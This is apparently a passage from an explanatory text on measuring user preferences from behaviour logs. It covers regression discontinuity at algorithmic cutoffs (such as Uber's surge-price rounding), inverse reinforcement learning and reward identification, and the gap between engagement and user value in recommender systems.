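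*Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that this effect varies widely. Self-control problems add less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. The estimated loss averages $4.62 per person over three weeks, although social media may still benefit people overall. The brief also notes that short-form video has grown greatly since the experiment, so the size of the problem may have changed.

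Habits make it harder to test a push by turning it on and off for the same people. If a company compared bonus users' behavior during the payments with the three weeks after, it would find a difference of 56 − 19 = 37 minutes a day, a third less than the true effect. Comparing them with people who were never offered the bonus avoids this error. Waiting longer between tests would reduce it only slowly, since the effect was still 12 minutes a day in the fourth to sixth weeks after the payments ended.

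## Regression discontinuity at algorithmic thresholds

Many algorithms compute a score for each person and act only if the score passes a cutoff. People just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike but get different treatment, so a company's logs may contain something close to an experiment even if the company never randomized anything. A regression discontinuity design compares the outcomes of these two groups.

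Suppose the health chatbot scores each user from 0 to 100 for familiarity with medical language, then writes clinical answers for users who score 50 or more and plain answers for the rest. Economists call this score the running variable, or running score. Suppose also that approval rises by half a percentage point with each point of the score, and that a clinical answer adds 5 percentage points. If scores are spread evenly, users who get clinical answers approve 30 percentage points more often than the others, but 25 of those percentage points come from differences between the users.

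If the company compares only users within 10 points of the cutoff, the difference shrinks to 10 points, and within 1 point it shrinks to 5.5. This maximum distance from the cutoff is called the bandwidth. A narrower bandwidth reduces the bias but leaves fewer users, which roughly triples the standard error here. Analysts therefore usually fit a line on each side and measure the gap between the two lines at the cutoff. In this example, the gap is exactly 5 points with either bandwidth because the trend is straight.

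Write S for the score, c for the cutoff and Y for the outcome. The design estimates

lim(s↓c) E[Y | S = s] − lim(s↑c) E[Y | S = s],

which is the average outcome just above the cutoff minus the average just below. This difference is the effect of the clinical answer at the cutoff under the continuity assumption: if everyone got the same kind of answer, average approval would change smoothly as the score passed 50.

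The example is a sharp design because the score alone determines which answer a user gets. In a fuzzy design, passing the cutoff changes only the probability of getting a particular answer. If users can override the chatbot's choice, perhaps 70 percent of those just above the cutoff get clinical answers, compared with 20 percent of those just below. A 4-point jump in approval at the cutoff then implies that clinical answers raise approval by 4/0.5 = 8 points among compliers there. This is the Wald ratio, with passing the cutoff as the instrument.

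### Surge prices at Uber

Uber raises its fares when ride requests exceed the available drivers. In 2015, its software computed a precise multiplier and then rounded it, so a computed surge of 1.249 gave a price of 1.2 times the base fare, while 1.251 gave 1.3 times. Cohen, Hahn and colleagues (2016) used this rounding in *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus* to estimate how much riders value UberX, the company's main service. Two of the five authors worked at Uber.

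The data cover about 48 million sessions from the first 24 weeks of 2015 in Chicago, Los Angeles, New York and San Francisco, including those in which someone saw the price and didn't request a ride. Riders requested a car in 62 percent of sessions at the base fare, and in 39 percent when fares averaged about two and a half times as much. But this comparison mixes the effect of the price with the effects of the rainstorms and concerts that cause high prices.

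At the 1.25 cutoff, conditions were nearly the same on both sides. The price rose by 8.3 percent, from 1.2 to 1.3 times the base fare, and the request rate fell by about 3 percent. The elasticity is the percentage change in requests divided by the percentage change in price, so here it is −3/8.3, or −0.36.

Cohen and colleagues repeated this at the other cutoffs, measuring each jump from sessions within 0.01 of the cutoff and controlling for expected waiting time. Most of the elasticities were between −0.4 and −0.6, and the combined estimate was −0.55, so a 10 percent higher price reduces requests by about 5.5 percent. Riders in Los Angeles responded less, with an elasticity of −0.33. A plain regression of requests on price gave only slightly smaller responses at low surge prices, so the bias from ignoring market conditions was modest in this case.

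### From elasticities to a demand curve

A demand curve gives the number of rides people would take at each price. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most they would pay and what they actually pay, added up over all rides. To see how the elasticities give both, suppose 1,000 riders accept a $10 base fare and the elasticity is −0.5 at every cutoff. Uber had no 1.1 price, so the first step is from 1.0 to 1.2:

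| Price | Riders still willing | Surplus added by this step |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1,000 | – |
| $12 | 900 | $2 × 900 = $1,800 |
| $13 | 863 | $1 × 863 = $863 |
| $14 | 829 | $1 × 829 = $829 |

Each of the 900 riders who would have paid $12 gains at least $2 by paying only $10. Each of the 863 who would have paid $13 gains at least another dollar, and so on.

Cohen and colleagues estimated that 104 million of the rides taken at the base fare would still have gone ahead at 1.2 times the price. The average fare was $13.30, so the first step adds 0.2 × $13.30 × 104 million, or about $277 million, of surplus. They continued up to 4.9 times the base fare, then did the same for rides taken at each surge price, starting from the price the rider paid. The total for the four cities in 2015 was $2.88 billion, with a standard error of $122 million. This is about $1.57 of surplus for each dollar spent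 on rides at the base fare.

The cutoffs identify only how riders near each cutoff respond to a small price change. The total also depends on several assumptions, most of which the researchers could vary:

| Assumption | Alternative | Change in surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Each elasticity also holds between cutoffs | Fit a smooth curve through the elasticities | −1% |
| The four cities have the same elasticities | Estimate each city separately | −7% |
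| Riders who see high prices respond like those who see the base fare | Reweight by place, time and past use of Uber | about +10% |
| The same | Drop periods of unusually high demand | +11% |
| Taxis and other alternatives are equally available during a surge | Estimate the effect of market conditions at a fixed price | −3% to −4% |
| Nobody would pay more than 4.9 times the base fare | Assume the last elasticity continues to hold | +34% |

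The last assumption alone changes the estimate by about eight times the reported standard error. It concerns prices that riders almost never saw, so more sessions near the existing cutoffs would not help.

Rounding also made it possible to check whether riders have worse alternatives during a surge. Riders with computed surges of 1.26 and 1.34 both pay 1.3 times the base fare, so any difference in their request rates must come from something other than price. Requests rose only slightly with the computed surge. Uber also limited how fast prices could increase, so some riders saw a multiplier of 1.5 when the computed surge was 3 or more. They were hardly more likely to request a ride than other riders who saw 1.5.

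The surplus is a short-run figure, roughly what riders would lose if UberX disappeared for a day while its competitors kept running. If UberX closed permanently, riders would find substitutes, and the annual loss could be smaller. On the other hand, *What is the social value of Uber?* (Marginal Revolution, 2016) objects that the method omits option value, the benefit of having a service available in case one needs it. *Demand and Consumer Surplus in the On-demand Economy* (Lam and Liu, 2017) estimates a gain of only 72 cents per dollar spent on Uber and Lyft in New York, using a model in which riders switch between kinds of transport. The two studies cover different places and services, but the gap between their estimates is a reason not to treat $1.57 as precise.

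### Algorithms with many inputs

Most learners use many inputs, so the cutoff becomes a boundary in a many-dimensional space. A learner may combine the inputs into one score, but a simple decision tree might produce only three scores, leaving nobody close to the cutoff. *Algorithm is Experiment* (Narita and Yata, 2021) therefore works with the inputs. For each case, it considers how often the algorithm would have recommended the treatment if the inputs had been slightly different.

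They call the answer the approximate propensity score:

p(x) = lim(δ→0) of the average of A(x*) over all x* within distance δ of x,

where A(x*) is the probability that the algorithm recommends the treatment for inputs x*. In practice, the analyst puts all continuous inputs on the same scale, draws many random points within a small distance δ of a case, runs the algorithm on each, and averages the results.

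Suppose the chatbot recommends a clinical answer only if a user's vocabulary and reading history both score above zero. For a user who scores 0.1 on vocabulary and 2 on reading history, about 75 percent of the points sampled within δ = 0.25 get the recommendation. For a user at −0.1 and 2, about 25 percent do. For a user at 1 and 2, all of them do, so the analyst drops that user. The analyst then runs two-stage least squares on the remaining users, with the recommendation as the instrument and the approximate propensity score as a control. With only one input, this is an ordinary regression discontinuity that fits the same slope on both sides of the cutoff.

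The same calculation works for algorithms that randomize for some people and follow a fixed rule for the rest. Narita and Yata simulated 10,000 people with 100 inputs each, of whom about 100 got random recommendations. The true effect among compliers was 0.56. Estimates from only the randomized people had a typical error of 0.37. Adding people near the boundary, with δ = 0.1, reduced it to 0.18. But with δ = 1, the analysis included people far from the boundary, and its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true effect only 19 percent of the time.

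Their application has the same trade-off. In 2020, the US government distributed $10 billion in pandemic relief to hospitals that met three conditions: a score of at least 20.2 percent on a measure of low-income patients, at least $25,000 of unpaid care per bed, and a profit margin of at most 3 percent. Eligibility raised a hospital's funding by about $14 million. A simple regression associates each extra $1 million with 5.6 more confirmed or suspected COVID-19 patients in a hospital, but the money went to hospitals that already had more patients. Near the boundary, the estimates are quite different:

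| δ | Hospitals used | Extra patients per $1 million | 95% interval | p-value for a difference in hospital characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 392 | −3.1 | −12.9 to 6.7 | 0.87 |
| 0.10 | 719 | −2.9 | −9.9 to 4.1 | 0.29 |
| 0.25 | 1,389 | 0.2 | −3.0 to 3.3 | below 0.01 |

Narita and Yata's conclusion that the funding had little or no effect is stronger than the evidence supports. The interval in the first row still includes 5.6 extra patients. The interval in the last row is narrow, but eligible and ineligible hospitals still differ clearly after the adjustment. The middle row is the best compromise, and it rules out 5.6 extra patients but not 4.

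A company can use this method on its own learner only if it can rerun the exact algorithm that made each decision. Narita and Yata also advise recording the algorithm's recommendation even if a person overrides it.

### What rankings and filters can reveal

When two items in a ranking have almost the same score, a tiny difference determines which one goes first. Comparing clicks on narrow winners and narrow losers measures the effect of position. Narayanan and Kalyanam (2015) did this for search ads in *Position Effects in Search Advertising and their Moderators*. *Performative Power* (2022) gives their estimate as 4.8 extra clicks per 1,000 impressions for first place over second.

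Position is a frame, like a default, and measuring its effect helps a learner correct for it. If the first ad gets 30 clicks per 1,000 views but would get only about 25 in second place, people probably prefer the second ad, which gets 27 there. This correction assumes that position matters equally for both ads. Narayanan told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that position makes little difference for brands people already know well, so one correction for all ads would be wrong.

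Moehring's *Personalization, Engagement, and Content Quality on Social Media* comes closest to using a ranking to learn preferences. It uses a discontinuity in Reddit's ranking algorithm to estimate how a post's rank affects the number of comments it gets, and then to identify a model of how users decide what to comment on. But a comment is an ambiguous sign of preference, because people also comment on posts they dislike.

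A filter with a cutoff could reveal which options people treat as substitutes. Suppose the health chatbot adds a third answer to the menu only if a quality checker scores it at 0.8 or higher:

| Quality score of third answer | Choose plain | Choose clinical | Choose third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below 0.8 (not shown) | 60% | 40% | – |
| Just above 0.8 (shown) | 41% | 38% | 21% |

The third answer takes 19 of its 21 percentage points from the plain one, so users treat those two as close substitutes. If continuity holds, the people on either side of the cutoff have the same mix of tastes, even though the chatbot selected the menus. A rise in the clinical answer's share would then violate regularity.

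No published study appears to have used a content filter in this way, though researchers have used filters to study other questions. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) uses cutoffs in Facebook's comment classifiers to estimate how removing a comment affects later rule-breaking. The design is fuzzy because user reports can get comments below the cutoff removed, and other systems can protect comments above it. *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* (2020) uses the cutoffs at which Wikipedia's software flags an edit to study how moderators respond.

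### Scores that people push past the cutoff

The comparison fails if people can adjust their own scores. *Regression Discontinuity Design under Self-selection* (2019) describes a search engine that shows an ad in the second sponsored position only if the ad's score exceeds 15.17. The score depends partly on the advertiser's bid, so advertisers who have low-quality ads but strongly want to appear can bid more to pass the cutoff.

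In an invented example, 1,000 ads score just below such a cutoff and 1,000 score just above it. Half of each group are good ads, which people click 6 percent of the time without the sponsored position, and half are weak ads, which people click 2 percent of the time without it. The position adds 1 percentage point for every ad, so the average click rate is 4 percent below the cutoff and 5 percent above. If the 500 weak ads below the cutoff then raise their bids and move above it, the average becomes 6 percent below and 4.3 percent above, and the sponsored position seems to lower the click rate.

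The analyst can detect manipulation by counting cases on each side of the cutoff, here 500 against 1,500, and by checking whether characteristics such as bids or past click rates jump there. Counting can miss manipulation if similar numbers of cases cross the cutoff in each direction. Keeping the score secret makes manipulation harder. Uber's riders, for example, saw only the rounded price.

### Other changes at the same cutoff

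A jump in the outcome may come from something else that changes at the cutoff. At Uber, expected waits fell by about 8 seconds where the price rose, partly because fewer people requested cars. Shorter waits attract riders, which would make them seem less sensitive to price. Cohen and colleagues measured the effect of waiting with another rounding rule. Uber estimated waits in seconds but showed riders whole minutes, so a few seconds could change the displayed wait by a minute. An extra minute lowered the request rate by about 1.7 percentage points, so an 8-second change would shift it by only about 0.2 points, compared with the 2-point fall at the price cutoffs.

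An analyst can run the same test on every other recorded feature of the situation, and can also look for jumps at false cutoffs, such as a computed surge of 1.22, where the price stays the same. A jump there would suggest that the fitted trend is wrong. Neither check can detect an unrecorded change at the real cutoff. If the chatbot switches to both clinical language and a more cautious tone at 50, the design identifies only their combined effect.

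### Results that hold only near the cutoff

The effect on people at the cutoff may differ from the effect on everyone else. *Causal Estimation of Position Bias in Recommender Systems Using Marketplace Instruments* (2022) compares its estimates with those of Hermle and Martini, who used the difference between the relevance scores of neighboring ads as the running variable. Their design measures the effect of position when two ads are equally relevant, and position may affect clicks far less when one ad is much more relevant than the other.

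When there are several cutoffs, as at Uber, researchers can estimate whether the effect varies with the score. Reweighting can make people near one cutoff resemble another group in recorded characteristics. But if the chatbot has only one cutoff, at 50, researchers can't tell from the data how users with a score of 10 would respond to clinical answers. The company would have to give some of those users clinical answers to find out.

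### A learner that moves the score or the cutoff

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) models a recommender that refits its predictions after every interaction, and in which each recommendation makes the user like similar items more. Passing the cutoff then affects both a user's tastes and their later scores, so users just above and just below it may no longer be alike.

Suppose the chatbot's running score now predicts whether a user likes clinical answers, and the company updates it weekly. In the first week, 1,000 users are just below the cutoff and 1,000 are just above, and half of each group like clinical answers. The users above the cutoff see a clinical answer. The 500 who like clinical answers click, and their scores rise far above the cutoff. The other 500 don't click, and their scores fall to just below the cutoff. In the second week, 1,000 new users arrive just above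 the cutoff, and half of them also like clinical answers.

Suppose also that, regardless of which answer they see, 80 percent of people who like clinical answers return to the chatbot, compared with 60 percent of the others. In the second week, 70 percent of users just above the cutoff return. Just below it, only a third of users now like clinical answers, so 66.7 percent return. The analyst would estimate that clinical answers raise the return rate by 3.3 percentage points, when the true effect is zero.

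Checking earlier exposure would reveal the problem, because a third of the users just below the cutoff have already seen a clinical answer and none of those just above have. The company can avoid the error by using each person's first score or freezing scores during the study.

Moving the cutoff causes a different error. If the company lowers it from 50 to 40 on weekends, users who score 45 get clinical answers only on weekends, when they may be in a different mood. Pooling all days would confuse the effect of the answer with the effect of the weekend. The analyst should measure each score's distance from the cutoff in force at the time and compare users only within the same period.

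Narita and Yata likewise assume a known, fixed algorithm, so a company that retrains its learner has to apply their method to each version separately. If it retrains every hour, each version may have too few users near the boundary for a useful estimate. The company can average the results across versions, but it should check for each version whether users' past choices differ on the two sides of the boundary.

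## Inferring rewards from sequences of decisions

The methods so far mostly treat each choice in isolation, but many choices also affect what happens later. A bus company that replaces an engine today will have fewer breakdowns next year, and someone who watches a video may get more videos like it. When people know this, their choices reflect present and future benefits combined. Economists call models of such decisions dynamic discrete choice models.

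The best-known example is John Rust's 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and had to decide when to replace each bus's engine. A new engine is expensive, but an old one costs more to run and may break down on the road. Rust inferred how Zurcher weighed these costs from the mileage at which he replaced engines.

Zurcher sometimes kept one engine and replaced another with the same mileage. The model attributes this to circumstances that he knew about and Rust didn't. Write s for the state (here the mileage), a for the action, and r(s,a) for the reward, which is the immediate payoff. The long-run value of an action is

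Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β·E[V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state, V is the value of being in a state, and the discount factor β, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the next period. If the hidden circumstances have the distribution behind the logit formula, the probability of each action follows the softmax rule:

P(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)), with V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,b)),

where the sums run over all available actions b. With two actions and β = 0, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

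Inverse reinforcement learning is the machine-learning version of the same problem. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economics and machine learning arrived at nearly the same mathematics. Economists mostly want to predict how people would respond to a new policy, while machine-learning researchers want a reward they can use to train a system. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of inferred drivers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

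Hotz and Miller showed in 1993 how to work backwards from choices to long-run values. Taking logarithms of the softmax rule gives

log[P(a|s) / P(b|s)] = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b).

If a manager keeps 90 percent of the engines that are in good condition and replaces the rest, keeping such an engine is worth log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 units, more than replacing it. But we can't tell from this how much of the 2.2 comes from this year's payoff and how much from future payoffs.

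### Two rewards behind the same decisions

Suppose an engine is either good or worn. A good engine becomes worn after a year, and a replaced one is good at the start of the next year. The manager gives next year half the weight of this year, so β = 0.5. Here are two possible rewards:

| | Keep good engine | Replace good engine | Keep worn engine | Replace worn engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −3 | −2 | −3 |
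| Alternative reward | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Under the true reward, worn engines are expensive to run and every replacement costs the same. Under the alternative, worn engines cost nothing to run, and the manager just dislikes replacing good ones. Both produce the same decisions:

| | Advantage of keeping, this year | Advantage of keeping, later | Total | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good engine, true reward | 3 | −0.76 | 2.24 | 90% |
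| Good engine, alternative reward | 2 | +0.24 | 2.24 | 90% |
| Worn engine, true reward | 1 | −0.76 | 0.24 | 56% |
| Worn engine, alternative reward | 0 | +0.24 | 0.24 | 56% |

Under the true reward, the manager would rather start next year with a good engine, but under the alternative he would prefer a worn one, because he can replace it for free.

There are infinitely many such rewards. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, and let

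r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − β·E[Φ(s′)].

The alternative reward uses Φ = 2 for good engines and Φ = 4 for worn ones. The amount subtracted this year cancels the amount added next year, so only today's Φ(s) remains, which is the same whatever the manager does. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) proves that every such reward fits the same choices. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with showing that no other reward does, if the discount factor and the effects of each action are known. The constant that Bradley-Terry leaves undetermined for each prompt is the case with β = 0.

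### Fixing one reward and the discount factor

The usual way to restore identification is to fix the reward of one action, called the anchor action, in every state. If the company knows that a replacement always costs 3, it can recover the other payoffs in three steps. The manager replaces 9.63 percent of good engines and 44.0 percent of worn ones.

1. The softmax rule at the anchor action gives V(s) = −3 + 0.5·V(good) − log P(replace|s). For a good engine, V = −3 + 0.5·V + 2.34, so V(good) = −1.32.
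2. For a worn engine, V = −3 − 0.66 + 0.82 = −2.84.
3. The long-run value of keeping a worn engine is V(worn) + log 0.56 = −3.42. Subtracting the discounted future, 0.5 × (−2.84), leaves a reward of −2, the true figure.

Some digital services have a natural anchor, such as the choice to quit. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people who read serialized fiction one episode at a time. The study assumed that a reader who quits gets a payoff of zero from then on, which made it possible to separate enjoyment of the current episode from anticipation of later ones. It could then simulate pricing policies, and found that it pays to charge for the most engaging episodes and give away the weaker ones.

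The analyst also needs to know the discount factor, β. An analyst who assumed that the bus manager ignores the future would estimate the payoffs from keeping good and worn engines as −0.76 and −2.76 instead of 0 and −2, and would still fit his decisions perfectly. Most studies assume a value for β. According to Rawat and Rust, choices can identify it under certain restrictions on rewards, provided people's beliefs about the future are accurate.

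### When the environment changes

Analysts often don't know any payoff for certain, so they set a convenient one to zero. In the bus example, they would arrive at the alternative reward by assuming that doing nothing has no cost, which may seem natural.

Kang calls fixing an anchor a normalization rather than a restriction, because the model can still represent any pattern of choices. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) notes that any anchor works if the aim is only to find a reward that matches behavior. But Rawat and Rust warn that the assumption is "far from innocuous" for predictions about a new environment.

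Suppose a manufacturer introduces an engine that never wears out, at the same price. The two rewards now give different predictions:

| | Worn engines replaced, before | Worn engines replaced, after |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 44% | 56% |
| Keeping set to zero | 44% | 40% |

A longer-lasting engine should make replacement more attractive. The normalized reward implies the opposite because it makes having a good engine a disadvantage, and the longer-lasting engine makes that disadvantage permanent. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports the same problem from Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2014), who found that a normalization can reverse the sign of a predicted effect when the discount factor or the consequences of actions change. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) argues that such a prediction only appears to be identified,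 since another equally arbitrary normalization would change it.

Setting the cost of replacement to zero would have been harmless here, because replacement costs the same for good and worn engines and the change would only add 3 to every payoff. Whether such a change is harmless depends on whether the anchor's true payoff varies between states.

The same problem occurs in robotics. In a 2018 experiment that Rawat and Rust describe, researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot from demonstrations and then disabled two of its legs. A standard method, whose inferred reward depended on how the robot moved in training, failed completely. With a method designed to separate the goal from the movement, the robot learned to crawl. That method is guaranteed to work only if actions have predictable effects and rewards depend only on the state, which is rarely true of people's choices.

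An analyst can identify the reward without an anchor by observing choices in several environments. If replacements of worn engines rose to 56 percent after the new engine arrived, this would rule out the alternative reward. In this example, choices before and after the change identify all four payoffs up to a common constant. Rawat and Rust cite a general proof for two environments in which actions have sufficiently different effects. The analyst still has to know the discount factor and assume that the payoffs didn't change.

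### Comparing policies without knowing the reward

Some questions can be answered without knowing the true reward. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that the logarithm of each choice probability can replace the reward when comparing two policies (rules for what to do in each state). This logarithm is one of infinitely many rewards that fit the choices. Switching between these rewards changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the difference in value between any two policies stays the same.

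In the bus example, starting with a worn engine and leaving out the hidden circumstances, the totals are:

| Reward used | Never replace | Replace every year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −4 | −6 | −2 |
| Alternative reward | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Log choice probabilities | −1.16 | −3.16 | −2 |

The method can also predict how people would behave if a platform removed an option, and how much worse off they would be. Van der Laan and colleagues derive confidence intervals that remain valid when flexible machine-learning models estimate the choice probabilities. The method's predictions hold only if the discount factor and the effects of each action stay the same, so the company could not use it to value the new engine.

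### Separating goals from mistakes

All of these results assume that people pursue their goals well, apart from random variation. If the bus manager keeps worn engines because he forgets to inspect them, the softmax model, fitted to his decisions, will imply that breakdowns don't bother him much.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that behavior alone can never separate goals from errors in pursuing them. The paper describes a person as a reward plus a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions. For any behavior and any reward, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward. The manager might want to save money and be good at it, have no goals and act from habit, or want to waste money and be so bad at it that he saves money instead. Watching him in more environments won't necessarily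 help, because his planner could err differently in each one.

When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both the goal and the planner barely lengthens this program, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether the manager is trying to save money and succeeding or trying to waste it and failing. An AI system that picked the wrong explanation would try to waste the company's money.

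They also conjecture that realistic accounts of human goals and biases are much more complex than trivial ones such as "he wants to do exactly what he does." This is less convincing. The trivial account has to include a full description of the behavior, and the shortest way to describe someone's behavior might be through their actual goals and biases. The realistic account would then be about as simple as the trivial one. The argument about reversed goals doesn't depend on this conjecture.

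Some assumption therefore has to come from outside the observed choices, but it can be modest. If we assume, as Chambers and colleagues do, that people choose what they prefer more often than not, we can rule out the incompetent waster. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, will be sufficient. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that we already share assumptions of this kind.

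A researcher can also list the errors that people might make. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates language models' preferences in repeated games together with their tendencies to repeat the previous action, look only one step ahead, or act at random. It reports a range of preferences that reflects the uncertainty about these errors. A model with a bias not on this list, such as always picking the first option, could still appear to have a preference it lacks.

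Mistakes often come from false beliefs, which additional information can help identify. If the bus manager thinks new engines last one year when they last ten, his reluctance to buy them looks like tolerance of breakdowns. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players. The researchers knew that a server wants to win the game, so they could use the direction of serves to infer what players believed about their chances.

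When neither goals nor beliefs are known, choices can sometimes identify both. In the model of *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026), choices between options whose outcomes are certain identify utility. Choices between a certain option and an uncertain one then identify the distribution of the person's beliefs. Researchers can also ask about beliefs directly, as Yamin and colleagues did when they asked AI systems for the probability of a disease before asking for a diagnosis. This requires honest answers, and it can't correct for mistakes that have nothing to do with beliefs, such as forgetting an inspection.

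### Choosing a future feed

When people use a recommender, the learner is part of their environment. Suppose a user enjoys an occasional prank video but knows that watching one will fill tomorrow's feed with them. Watching is worth 1 unit more than skipping today but lowers the value of later feeds by 2 units. The net value of watching is therefore −1 relative to skipping, so under the softmax rule the user watches 27 percent of the time. A learner that treats each choice as a rating would infer that the user dislikes prank videos.

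The learner could find out by sometimes telling users that a video won't affect their recommendations. These invented users would respond differently:

| | Value of watching now | Effect on later feed | Watches normally | Watches if the feed won't change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys one prank video but not a feed full of them | +1 | −2 | 27% | 73% |
| Dislikes prank videos | −1 | 0 | 27% | 27% |
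| Is bored by a lecture but wants a more serious feed | −1 | +2 | 73% | 27% |

If the app shows the message for a random sample of videos, the log odds with the message identify the value of watching now, and the change in log odds identifies the value of the effect on the feed. This works only if users believe the message and the message doesn't otherwise change how they choose.

The first user's skip is informative, because this user doesn't want a feed full of pranks, but it would be a mistake to conclude that they never want to see one. The same mistake can happen with a health chatbot. Someone might give a thumbs-down to a correct but long answer to get shorter answers in future, and the reward model would learn that the answer was bad.

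Users act on their beliefs about the algorithm, even when those beliefs are wrong. Economists usually assume that people have accurate beliefs about the consequences of their actions. That is plausible for a maintenance manager with years of experience, but few people know how a recommender uses their skips, and companies keep changing the rule. A user may avoid a video because of a rule that the company dropped last year.

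This also limits the method of van der Laan and colleagues. It can compare ways of using the current recommender, such as watching everything or skipping all prank videos, but the company usually wants to know whether users would be better off with a different recommender. Changing the recommender changes the consequences of each choice, so the company needs an anchor or data from more than one recommender.

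### People who are still learning what they like

Someone who picks a comedy to find out whether they like comedies is also choosing partly to inform later choices. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer from such a person in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. The observer might be a recommender system whose user tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The user has fixed tastes but discovers them by watching.

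What the recommender can infer depends on how the user learns. If we know only that the user eventually does about as well as if they had picked their favorite genre every time, the recommender can find that favorite by copying the user's latest choice. With enjoyment measured from 0 to 1, its total shortfall compared with always picking the favorite exceeds the user's own by at most 1. But it can't learn how much the user likes anything else. A person who always picks thrillers may hate every other genre or like them all equally, and watching them pick more thrillers won't show which is true. The recommender therefore won't know what to suggest once the service runs out of thrillers.

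The recommender can learn more from a user who keeps varying their choices. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a user who follows the softmax rule using their current estimates of what they like, and whose estimates approach the truth. They prove that the recommender can then recover the strength of every preference, up to a common constant, from the overall share of each choice, if it knows how noisy the user's choices are and the user keeps choosing every option often enough.

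Early choices bias the estimate, though the bias shrinks as choices accumulate. Suppose a user prefers thrillers to comedies by 1 unit, which means eventually picking thrillers 73 percent of the time, but chooses evenly for the first 20 films while still learning their own tastes. After 100 films, thrillers make up about 68.5 percent of choices, which implies a preference of 0.78. After 1,000 films, the estimate is 0.98. Dropping the first 20 films would remove the bias, but that requires knowing when the user stopped learning.

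The theory assumes that the observer only watches and that the user can try every option. A real recommender also influences what the user can try. If it stops showing documentaries after a few early skips, a user who would have come to enjoy them may never find out, and the log will contain only the skips.

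## When choices misreport values or the learner changes them

Random menus, instruments and cutoffs can help a company predict what people will choose. But even if its predictions are perfect, people may choose things they don't value, and the learner may change what they want.

### Impulsive and reflective choice

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl, although the guest would rather have it out of reach. In their model, a user has an impulsive self that reacts to the current item and a reflective self that looks ahead. The reflective self decides whether to visit the platform. If an item then appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. They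 take the reflective self's preferences to be the user's real ones.

Each item is worth v on average to the reflective self until it has had enough, and takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. The impulsive self carries on with probability p. The expected value and length of a visit are then

value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p), and length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

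The first term of each formula covers the items the user wants, and the second covers the items they watch afterwards on impulse. If v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the user wants 10 items on average and gains 0.5 from each. As the content becomes harder to put down, this happens:

| Chance of an impulse to continue | Items watched on impulse | Total items | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
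| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | – | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

Engagement rises by half as the value of the visit falls to zero, and then the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only p changes, sessions are longest when a visit is worth nothing to the user.

Better content can also make sessions longer. If p stays at zero and the user comes to want 13 items instead of 10, the value of a visit rises from 5 to 6.5. A randomized experiment would correctly measure three extra items per session both here and in the third row of the table, where the value falls to 2. The company therefore can't tell from session length whether visits have become more or less valuable.

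Content that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable, so it isn't always bad for users. If v = 1.5 + 0.4p, the value of a visit rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5. It then falls, reaching zero at about p = 0.9, where sessions are again longest.

In this model, the number of visits is more informative than their length, because the reflective self controls how often the user visits. Users with better things to do would stop coming first, so visits would start to fall before most users lost all the benefit. The number of visits is a reliable signal only if people correctly predict what a visit will be worth to them.

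Better menus can close the gap between engagement and value when people choose what they value and the only problem is that every click counts the same. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) model a platform that shows two items at a time. Popular items are worth 1 unit to everyone. If 1 percent of people are fans of a niche, its items are worth 99 units to them and −1 to everyone else. When fans are rare enough, a platform that maximizes clicks never shows niche items, so it never finds the fans. Showing one popular and one niche item at first would reveal the fans, and most people could still pick the popular item. With rare fans and a patient platform, this lowers engagement by 0.12 percent and raises utility by 53 percent. The gain is so large because the model assumes that fans value niche items very highly. In the example, fans alone add almost 1 unit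 to average utility.

### One signal with a known meaning

When people choose things they don't value, the company needs information about value from outside their choices. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, show that knowing the meaning of a single behavior can provide much of this information. They call this behavior the anchor, and it has the same role as the action with a known payoff in the bus engine example.

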